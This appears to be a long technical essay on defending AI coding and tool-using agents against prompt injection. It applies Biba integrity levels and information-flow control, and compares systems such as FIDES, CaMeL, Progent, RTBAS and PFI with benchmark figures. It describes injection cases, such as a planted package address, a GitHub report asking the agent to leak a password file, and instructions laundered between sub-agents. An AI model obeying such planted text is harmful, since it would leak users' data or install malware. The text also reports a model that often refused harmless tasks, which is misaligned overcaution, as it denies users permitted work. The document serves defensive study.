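Developers have tried to build something like Biba's levels into the model. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which gives some sources priority over others and ranks plain data lowest. The roles in Codex's prompts are ranked in a similar way. But a trained model has only learned a tendency to prefer the higher source, while a reference monitor compares two levels and refuses any access the policy forbids.

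That tendency can be weak. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success. The ranking is also harder to maintain in long conversations, and *IHDec* (2026) tries to preserve it over many turns by changing how the model selects its output.

Later models resist single attempts much better, but an attacker who can publish many pages gets many attempts. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks much better than others.

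Another approach is to train the model on a stricter format. LLMON, the format described in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), wraps every instruction and every piece of data in its own labelled block. The model learns to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names the instruction and its data. Some training examples include up to three competing instructions, so that the model learns to ignore any that no call names. The format resembles a parameterised query, but it relies on the model learning to respect the blocks, whereas a database's parser enforces the structure of a query.

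*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's input layer. The harness labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by a right angle, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "install" then has a different embedding in an instruction than in a web page, so the model can tell the two uses apart from the first layer. A stranger can't forge the label by typing a delimiter, because the label depends on where the harness got the text.

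They fine-tuned several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, with no attacks among them. For comparison, they gave standard versions of the same models special markers and a prompt explaining which parts were data. ASIDE raised the SEP score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over these versions, with little change in how useful the models were. It also made prompt injection less successful, on average across the models:

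| Test of prompt injection | Attack success with markers and a prompt | Attack success with ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

An older design called ISE, which adds a learned set of numbers to each data token, did barely better than the markers, so how a design marks the data matters. But even with ASIDE, more than a third of the unfamiliar StruQ attacks succeeded. Rotation reliably marks which text is data, but the data still passes through the same attention as the instructions, and the model has to learn how to use the signal. ASIDE also needs someone to decide the label in advance. That is simple for an email but not for an agent's notes, which may contain both a user's correction and a stranger's advice.

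Attackers who knew a defence and adapted to it have defeated most published defences that work inside the model.

### What real validation would require

If a model can't reliably recognise an order by where it came from, it would have to judge whether the content deserves to affect its decision. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a standard for this, which they call *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be an addition to the material that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that a correct reasoner would reach the same answer without it. Then, for every such δ,

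J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the addition.

One example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. Someone adds a sentence claiming that leading experts regard the paper as the best work in its field. The paper's contribution hasn't changed, so the agent's verdict shouldn't change either. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss the sentence because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

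The equation is very hard to verify because it has to hold for every irrelevant addition. Testers can try thousands of sentences and still miss one that an attacker could use. Qu and colleagues accept that neither detection nor filtering can guarantee that it holds. Designers can protect an agent's choice of tools by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, but a reviewing agent has to read the paper because the paper is its evidence.

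Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful, and reply that defining it reveals a gap that existing defences overlook. This is fair, but the package example raises a further difficulty. Whether the page's advice is irrelevant depends on who controls the address. If an honest party still controls it, a correct reasoner might well use the address, and the decision ought to change. If somebody has taken it over, the decision ought to stay the same, even though the page's wording can be identical in both cases.

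Reading a page more carefully isn't enough for the kind of validation Biba required. Even a model that judged text perfectly would need outside evidence, such as a signature from the package's publisher or a company list of approved sources.

### The model's starting level is an assumption

Biba's rules can at best preserve the trustworthiness a session starts with, and nobody has verified the AI model. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, explains why an unverified subject is a bigger problem for integrity than for confidentiality. Controlling what a program reads prevents it from leaking secrets, because it can't leak what it hasn't read, but the program can write bad data without having read any. For example, an AI model that has opened only the instruction file can still invent a package name.

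It is therefore unclear what level a session should start at. Giving it the developer's level treats the model as if it were as reliable as the developer. Biba's auditing variant instead gives everything the lowest level of whatever went into it. Companies train language models on large amounts of public web text, so every session would start at level 1, before opening any page. Under the no write-up rule, the session could then never change the developer's working folder.

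In practice, the developer or the company endorses the model by deciding that it is good enough to start at level 2 or 3. Tests and experience may justify that decision, but they provide much weaker assurance than the program verification Biba had in mind.

### Agents tested against classical security principles

Niu and colleagues compared agents like OpenClaw with ordinary computer systems to find protections that the agents lacked. They likened the context to a program's memory, the stored notes to a file system, and *skills* to applications. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users install. *Plugins* are add-ons that run as code inside the harness. The researchers found that current designs violate five established security principles, and built the SafeClawArena benchmark around these principles. They ran its tasks on OpenClaw, SeClaw and NemoClaw, with five models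 on each.

| Principle | How current agents violate it | Kind of attack | Average success on OpenClaw | Average success on SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation and least privilege | Skills share the context with the user's request, and add-ons get all the agent's privileges | Malicious skills and plugins | 68% | 25% |
| Protection of stored state | Memory, configuration and logs have no integrity checks | Tampering with memory or configuration | 56% | 45% |
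| Checks at boundaries | All outgoing calls share one set of credentials | Leaks of credentials | 43% | 31% |
| Separation of data and instructions | Text in a document has the same authority as the user's request | Prompt injection through documents | 54% | 45% |

SeClaw's largest advantage came from removing support for plugins bundled with skills. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used, because a plugin's code runs without passing through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, but its users can't extend the agent with bundled plugins.

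SeClaw's text checks helped much less. Where it used a second model to screen documents, attacks succeeded only 6 percentage points less often than on OpenClaw. Where it audited memory and kept snapshots of it, the attacks these measures targeted succeeded about 1 point less often. These figures compare whole platforms, so other differences between the two may also have contributed.

The results also show that it would be hard to assign a model a level, because a model that deserves level 2 in one harness may not deserve it in another. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 22% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. On SeClaw, the rate fell to 22% for GPT-5.4 and barely changed for Opus. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of attacks using injected documents rose from 58% on OpenClaw to 71% on SeClaw.

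The most resistant model did not do best on every task. On NemoClaw, Niu and colleagues asked agents to run a helper script that came with a skill and contained hidden malicious code. In 8 of 20 tasks, Opus ran the malicious part while GPT-5.4 declined. Niu and colleagues attribute this to Opus being better at following instructions, since the user had asked it to run the script.

### Tool permissions that ignore what the agent has read

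A harness can also restrict what an agent does, whatever text has influenced the model. In Progent, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, ordinary software checks every tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. Each rule specifies a tool and the arguments it may take. The developer could, for instance, let the installer fetch packages only from the company's own registry. An attempt to install from the page's address would then fail, even if the model had inferred that the user wanted it.

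Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking and messaging while some of its tools return text with planted instructions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Because AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to target Progent, Shi and colleagues also built attacks that were. These succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time.

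Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test independently with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They used eight user tasks in each of three applications and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adapted attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine step already authorised by somebody.

| Application | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
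|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Overall, Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In banking, it stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace application, no attacks had succeeded without Progent, and adding it halved the number of completed tasks. In one of these tasks, the model read a planted instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it, and answered the user's question. The runs with Progent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

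The test covers only one weak model, a few tasks and a single adapted attack. That attack did worse than the ordinary one on average, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making it sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. A stronger attack might do better, particularly one that uses only permitted tools.

By default, a language model writes Progent's rules for each task and can loosen them after reading what the tools return. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adapted attack at this model. Ordinary software checks each tool call, but untrusted text can still influence the rules it applies. People can write the rules by hand instead, although Qu and colleagues doubt that this is practical for agents with large numbers of third-party tools.

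Even strict, hand-written rules block only the actions their author thought to forbid. If the page recommends a harmful package already in the company's registry, the installation goes through. The rules also don't prevent a misleading summary or a bad recommendation, since neither requires a forbidden tool call.

Progent checks a tool's name and arguments, but not where the arguments came from. If the developer sometimes needs packages from outside the registry, a fixed rule has to allow them whether the address came from the developer or from a stranger's page. To treat the two cases differently, the harness would have to track what the session has read.

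## Lowering a session's integrity level after it reads untrusted text

To track what a session has read, a harness can apply Biba's low-water-mark policy in four steps:

1. When text enters the context, the harness gives it a level according to its source.
2. The harness sets the level of the context to the lowest level of any text in it: level(context) = min(level(t₁), …, level(tₙ)).
3. Whatever the model writes next gets that level too, because any of the text may have influenced it.
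4. Before running a tool call, the harness compares this level with the level the call requires. If the context is too low, the harness refuses the call or asks a person.

In the package example, suppose Monday's session reads the build server's log before it searches the web. The notes file and the developer's machine are still at level 3, and the agent also has a scratch file at level 1.

| What the session has just read | Session level | Change the instruction file, the notes file or the machine | Start a build | Write to the scratch file |
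|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's message and the instruction file | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The build server's log | 2 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| The web page | 1 | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

Reading the log is enough to stop the session from installing anything. After opening the page, the session can still read every file. It can also send a search query to a stranger's server, because that server is at level 1. The no write-up rule allows the query even if it contains a password, because the rule protects only integrity.

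### LOMAC, a low-water-mark policy for Linux

Operating systems have used this policy. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on for the Linux kernel with two levels: high for system programs and their settings, and low for most users' files, downloads and the network. When a high-level process reads a low-level file or receives anything from the network, LOMAC lowers the process's level and never raises it again. Any program the process starts afterwards also begins at the low level.

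Fraser notes that LOMAC cannot tell a program that a hostile file has taken over from one that has read the file and still works properly, so it lowers the integrity level of both. A harness likewise cannot tell whether a web page has taken over the model that opened it.

LOMAC makes exceptions for some programs whose job is to copy low-level data to a higher level. The system logger copies messages from low-level programs into a high-level log, and a tool called lup copies downloaded updates into the protected area, presumably after an administrator has checked them. LOMAC never lowers the integrity level of these programs, so it would not stop an attacker who took one over from damaging the system. Using lup amounts to endorsement (raising the integrity level of data), which Biba's own policies lacked.

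Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on an experienced user's workstation and forgot to mention it, and the user didn't notice for 11 days. The user was working only lightly on the machine, but LOMAC was also designed to be unobtrusive. Its levels roughly followed the existing division between the administrator's files and everyone else's, so it mostly blocked changes that ordinary users couldn't make anyway. A version with three levels was more intrusive, because users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels. A coding agent is closer to the three-level version, because its owner wants it to read the web and then change the project.

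### Label creep

Because a session's level can only fall, long sessions tend to end up at the bottom. This is called *label creep*. Suppose 5% of an agent's reads are untrusted and each read is independent of the others. The chance that a session is still trusted after n reads is then 0.95ⁿ. After 14 reads it is just under half, and after 40 it is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

So only about 13% of such sessions would still be trusted. If 1% of reads were untrusted, the figure would be about 67%.

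An agent that searches the web usually opens several pages, so untrusted reads cluster in some sessions. More sessions therefore stay trusted than the formula predicts, because it assumes that reads are independent. Order also matters. A session that opens an untrusted page after finishing its edits no longer needs the access it loses, but an agent that is fixing an error usually has to read about it before editing.

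### How FIDES labels and hides data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that enforces a policy of this kind while limiting label creep. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves through a system.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

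The system prompt and the user's messages normally start as trusted. A tool can give its whole result one label or label each field separately, for example marking an email's sender as trusted and its body as untrusted. The model's reply gets the combined label of all the messages and tool descriptions it received. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

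Before each tool call, ordinary software can check two policies:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if both the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data.

The confidentiality policy alone would not prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker can learn.

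With labels and checks alone, a session would become untrusted as soon as a tool returned a web page. To avoid this, FIDES stores part of a tool's result in a variable if that part would make the context's label more restrictive. The *planner*, the model that chooses the next step, receives only the variable's name, so its context stays trusted. Any field already as trusted as the context remains visible.

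Suppose the user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the variable that holds the emails, and the harness fills in the text just before the tool runs. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

The planner can open a variable to see what it contains, but this makes the context untrusted. It can also send a question about the variable to a separate model that has no tools, and the answer comes back in another variable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

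In the package example, the separate model could extract the address, and the planner could pass it to the installer without reading it. The harness would still refuse the call if the policy required a trusted address. But the agent could repeat the advice in its answer to the developer, because Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential.

FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while free text has no such limit. A policy may let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. This is a limited form of endorsement, but a single bit can still do harm. If the question is whether a package is safe, the author of the untrusted page only has to make the answer "yes". The label also doesn't count answers, so a hundred such answers can carry a hundred bits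 of untrusted influence under the same label.

### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts every tool result directly into its context. With policy checks on, the basic planner is close to a plain low-water-mark system.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel tasks completed | Banking tasks completed | Slack tasks completed |
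|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack on the basic planner, but in runs without attacks they halved its average completion rate, from about 84% to 42%. Hiding data in variables recovered some of that loss, and FIDES with checks averaged 50%, also without attacks. Without checks, some attacks succeeded because the planner could open an untrusted variable and continue as normal.

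Part of the remaining loss came from the model confusing variable names or opening data it didn't need. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted.

The zeros depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo recorded a few successes even with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected and excluded these because the harness had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only the text of an answer. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a developer would label fields correctly.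 Narisetty and colleagues add that such systems have been tested mainly against fixed sets of attacks, not against attackers who adapt to them.

FIDES doesn't fully track *implicit flows*, in which untrusted data affects a decision without appearing in the result. If a tool returns three emails with hidden contents, the planner can still count them, and a stranger can change the count by sending another. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because they think closing it would block too many tool calls.

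*SPA* (2026) closes part of it for agents that write out a plan before acting. Each step takes into account the label of the decision that led to it:

level(step) = min(level(decision), level(inputs))

If a plan runs an upgrade only when a web page mentions a certain error, the upgrade is at level 1, even though the command contains no text from the page. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also tracks how data influences decisions, and argues that ignoring this influence is hardest to justify where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model. Its guarantee is probabilistic because a model's output is partly random.

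### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. In the example, an attacker files a report with a hidden request for the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment.

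The tool that fetches the report labels it untrusted and public. Suppose the model follows the attacker's request and reads the password file, which the harness allows. The file is private, so the context becomes private as well as untrusted. The harness then blocks the comment, because the commenting tool accepts only public data. If the attacker had asked the agent to change a file in the repository instead, the harness would have blocked the change because the context was untrusted. A developer can set the harness to require a person's approval in such cases.

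The example lets the model read the report directly. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and uses a separate model to process them.

Labels are optional, though, and the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a web search tool, strangers' pages enter the context as trusted text, and the later checks will pass. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but every unlabelled tool would then add to label creep.

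### Counting only the text that influenced an answer

Another way to reduce label creep is to ignore untrusted text that did not affect the session's next tool call. A session may open ten pages and use none of them in that call.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller context that would support the same answer. They first run the model on everything. They then measure how likely the model would be to give that answer if it had only the text at or above some higher level L. The text below L counts as unnecessary if

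utility(answer, all text) − utility(answer, text at level L or above) ≤ λ

Utility here measures how predictable the answer is to the model, and λ is the most utility the designer is willing to lose. If the loss is within that limit, the system discards the original answer, runs the model again on the smaller context, and returns the new answer with the higher integrity level.

The second run makes this safe because it generates the new answer from a context without the discarded text. If the estimate is wrong, or an attacker has manipulated it, the answer gets worse, but untrusted text doesn't get a trusted label.

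Such mistakes were common in a test with pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles. The smaller of two Llama-2 models raised the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, and in 23% of those it dropped a label that the answer needed. For the larger model, the figures were 39% and 19%. Asking the models which documents they had used worked much worse. On a synthetic test, the smaller model's account was exactly right 1.6% of the time and the larger model's 12.7%, compared with 86% for the method of Siddiqui and colleagues. Llama-2 is old, and newer models may describe their sources better.

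In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a *screener* first marks the parts of the history that the next step seems to need. The system combines the labels of those parts and removes everything with a label more restrictive than the result. The model then chooses a tool call based on what remains. If the call breaks the policy, the system asks the user.

One version of the screener is a second language model. The other uses a trained classifier to make predictions from a small open model's attention to each part of the history. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data, but another model's attention is at best indirect evidence of what GPT-4o will need. As with permissive propagation, the removal step keeps the screener's errors from weakening security.

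On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. When there were no attacks, it completed about 10% fewer tasks with the language-model screener and 7% fewer with the attention-based one. Completion of the Slack tasks fell to 22% and 33%, respectively, because many of these tasks require the agent to read a website and act on it. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without a person's approval, and their test did not include an approval step. RTBAS also roughly doubled the cost and running time of the banking tasks.

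Neither system proves which text influenced an answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem, and says that for now the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. The problem is hard because, in Pant and colleagues' equation, any passage with a nonzero attention weight contributes something. *GIF* (2026) tries to measure how much each passage contributes by slightly changing its embeddings and checking how far the model's output probabilities shift. Someone using this method still has to decide how small a shift is safe to ignore.

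Permissive propagation and RTBAS avoid the problem because text removed from a model's context can't influence it. But if the screener drops a page warning that a package is malicious, the agent may install the package. Removal also doesn't help in the earlier package example, because the agent needs the page to learn the address.

### What a fresh context restores

In LOMAC, the subject is a process, which may keep what it has read in memory until it ends. A language model's weights don't change during a session, so the influence of a hostile page is in the context, and the context should be assigned the integrity level. If the harness starts a new context with only the developer's message and the instruction file, that context can start at level 3, even if the same model has just read the page.

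If the harness deletes the page from the old context, it would also have to delete everything the model wrote after reading it, or at least keep that text at level 1, because the model may have repeated the page's advice. A summary made to save space needs the lowest level of anything it summarises. Microsoft is considering *label decay*, which would relax labels as the harness compresses the history, but even a short summary can preserve an address from the untrusted text.

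A session includes more than its context. A script that the agent started after reading the page may still be running, and under LOMAC's rule it would keep the lower level. Files the session wrote also remain, and a new session that reads them will also drop to the lower level, provided the files' labels were kept in storage. A later version of LOMAC is less strict and lets a program start at a lower level and keep the ability to rise again, according to DragonFly BSD's manual page *mac lomac.4*. For an agent, this would be safe only if the harness also cleared the context.

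Starting a fresh context restores the session's permissions but discards what it learned. The developer can carry the address over by reading the agent's answer, checking the address and typing it into the new session. This counts as endorsement because a person has made the decision. But a busy developer may paste in the whole answer without checking it.

### When the source label is wrong

As in Willison's example, the harness then labels the pasted advice as the developer's own, at level 3, and the agent installs the package. FIDES would have the same problem because it trusts the user's messages by default. In one of the AgentDojo tests of RTBAS, the system trusted text containing a possible injection because the user had written it. Zhong and colleagues call this a major limitation of any label-based system.

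A harness could give pasted text a lower integrity level than typed text. But developers also paste their own code and settings, which would lower the session's level just as much. Asking the developer where each piece came from would be more accurate, but people who face many such questions tend to stop reading them.

Tools can also mislabel text. A company's build server may be at level 2, but its log can include messages from developers of outside packages. A shell command can download a web page, and a harness that labels all shell output as trusted will label the page as trusted too. Zhong and colleagues describe how one tool can undo another's labels. In their example, an agent sends a private message, and a second tool then returns the sent messages as public data. The same can happen to integrity labels if the second tool labels its results as trusted.

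Finer labels help if the developer knows who controls each field. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated the subject lines as untrusted and hid them from the planner but showed it the amounts, and the planner changed the password because one amount was large. This broke no policy, but anyone who sends the user money chooses both the amount and the subject line, so outside the benchmark, a stranger might be able to trigger the change with a large payment.

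A system needs a default label for text whose source is unknown. RTBAS and Microsoft's release treat unlabelled text as trusted and public, while Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving it the most restrictive label. Costa and colleagues consider relabelling an untrusted document as trusted after it passes a prompt-injection detector, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee because the detector can be wrong.

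## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Under Biba's strict policy, a coding agent at level 3 can't open a stranger's web page. Designers work around this restriction by splitting the agent into two subjects. The *planner*, at level 3, decides which tools to call and receives only trusted text. The *reader*, at level 1, is a second model that handles web pages and mail and has no tools.

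The planner and the reader then both obey the read rule, but the planner still needs information from the page, and anything the reader writes is also at level 1. The planner therefore has to use the reader's answer without reading it.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split. His design also has a controller, which is ordinary software that runs the tools and stores their results in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, it works like this:

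1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into the reader's prompt.
3. The controller stores the reader's summary as VAR2 and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
4. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete the user's messages, the reader may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting them, and the order never reaches the planner. Willison allows one exception, in which the reader sorts a text into one of several fixed categories and the controller passes the category to the planner after checking that it is on the list.

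Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but the reader model takes the address from the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can change the address, and the agent will send the document to the new one.

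In the package example, the planner could likewise have the installer use the address in VAR2 without any check. The pattern protects the agent's *control flow* (which tools it calls and in what order) but not its *data flow* (the values passed to those tools).

The difference matters less when the user supplies the important values. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) summarises a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, using an example in which the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a named boss. A hostile calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email, but the recipient comes from the user's request.

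### How CaMeL handles one request

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL in 2025 to protect both kinds of flow. Its planner writes the whole task as a short program before either model reads anything untrusted. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The program would look roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
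address = ask_reader("Bob's address", message, type=email_address)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where the email came from and who may read it.
2. It passes the email to the reader, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
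3. It labels the address as derived from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
4. Before it sends the reminder, it checks a policy, which might allow only trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

The interpreter acts as a reference monitor and labels each value separately, so an untrusted email doesn't lower the integrity level of the whole session, although it would under the low-water-mark policy. FIDES, covered above, also labels values, but its planner chooses one step at a time.

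To install the package, the planner could write a program that searches the web, has the reader extract an address, and passes the address to the installer. A policy could require the developer's approval for any address outside the company's registry. This approval is an endorsement, only as reliable as the developer's check of the address. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may tire of approving requests.

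### CaMeL's results and newer figures

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. None of the kinds of attack it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The policies can have a larger drawback. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks when they are on. The same paper presents an agent that has machine-checked security proofs and always keeps its checks on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

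*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. It divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents that a main agent could call, and ran CaMeL without its policies in every agent. The test therefore measures the drawbacks of fixing the plan in advance, but not those of the policies.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
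|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL lowered the completion rates of the two newest models by about 15 percentage points or less, while GPT-4.1's fell by 40. A stronger planner is better at foreseeing what its program will need. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack, and this partly explains its low scores. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

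GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points without preventing any attacks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. The argument for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends more on CaMeL's guarantee than on benchmark scores.

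*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports less favourable results for CaMeL. On newly written attack cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through and kept 90% of tasks working. A developer who cares about average results might prefer the filter, but an attacker can keep rewording a page until the filter misses the injected text.

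### When one planner calls another

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the October test passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks the main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a request to email the data to an outside address. The main agent's planner never reads that request, but its program pastes the summary into an instruction for a notification agent.

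The notification agent's planner treats that instruction as if it came from its user, and writes a program with an extra step that emails the records to the outsider. Each agent kept untrusted tool results away from its planner, but the text lost its untrusted label when one agent passed it to the next. This loss of origin is called *laundering*, and the delegation messages that Claude Code sends to its sub-agents carry the same danger.

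The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call from one agent to another into a message and a set of variables. The message contains instructions and can't depend on any tool's output. Everything that came from a tool goes into the variables, which the receiving planner can't read. This stopped all the attacks, but completion rates fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

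CaMeL's planner has to plan every step in advance. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a more flexible design called PFI. Its trusted agent does the planning and chooses each step after the previous one finishes. This agent receives untrusted results only as identifiers such as #DATA0. A separate, untrusted agent reads the actual text and may have a few harmless tools, such as web search.

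PFI alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive tool call or the final answer, and when the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in an untrusted text. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context as though it were trusted.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the second situation with a user who asks the agent to find a program's installation guide online and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide that would install malware. CaMeL cannot directly turn such a guide into new steps, because its planner has already written the program. PFI can, but it relies on the user to recognise the fake.

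In PFI's main comparison on AgentDojo, an unprotected agent completed 81% of tasks, but only 12% without an attack also succeeding. PFI raised the second figure to 62%. The tests used models from 2024, and many of PFI's failures happened because the models misused the identifiers.

No attacks succeeded against PFI, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the agent warned the user. They didn't test how often real users would approve a dangerous request. On AgentDojo, PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call, and used 91% more tokens than the unprotected agent. On a set of command-line tasks, PFI used 254% more tokens than the unprotected agent.

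### Planning without seeing the screen

Some agents operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. They are harder to split, because one screenshot can show both the program's own buttons and a stranger's comment. The same click can also open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that never sees the screen. The planner writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A reader that can process images looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were alternatives that never ran.

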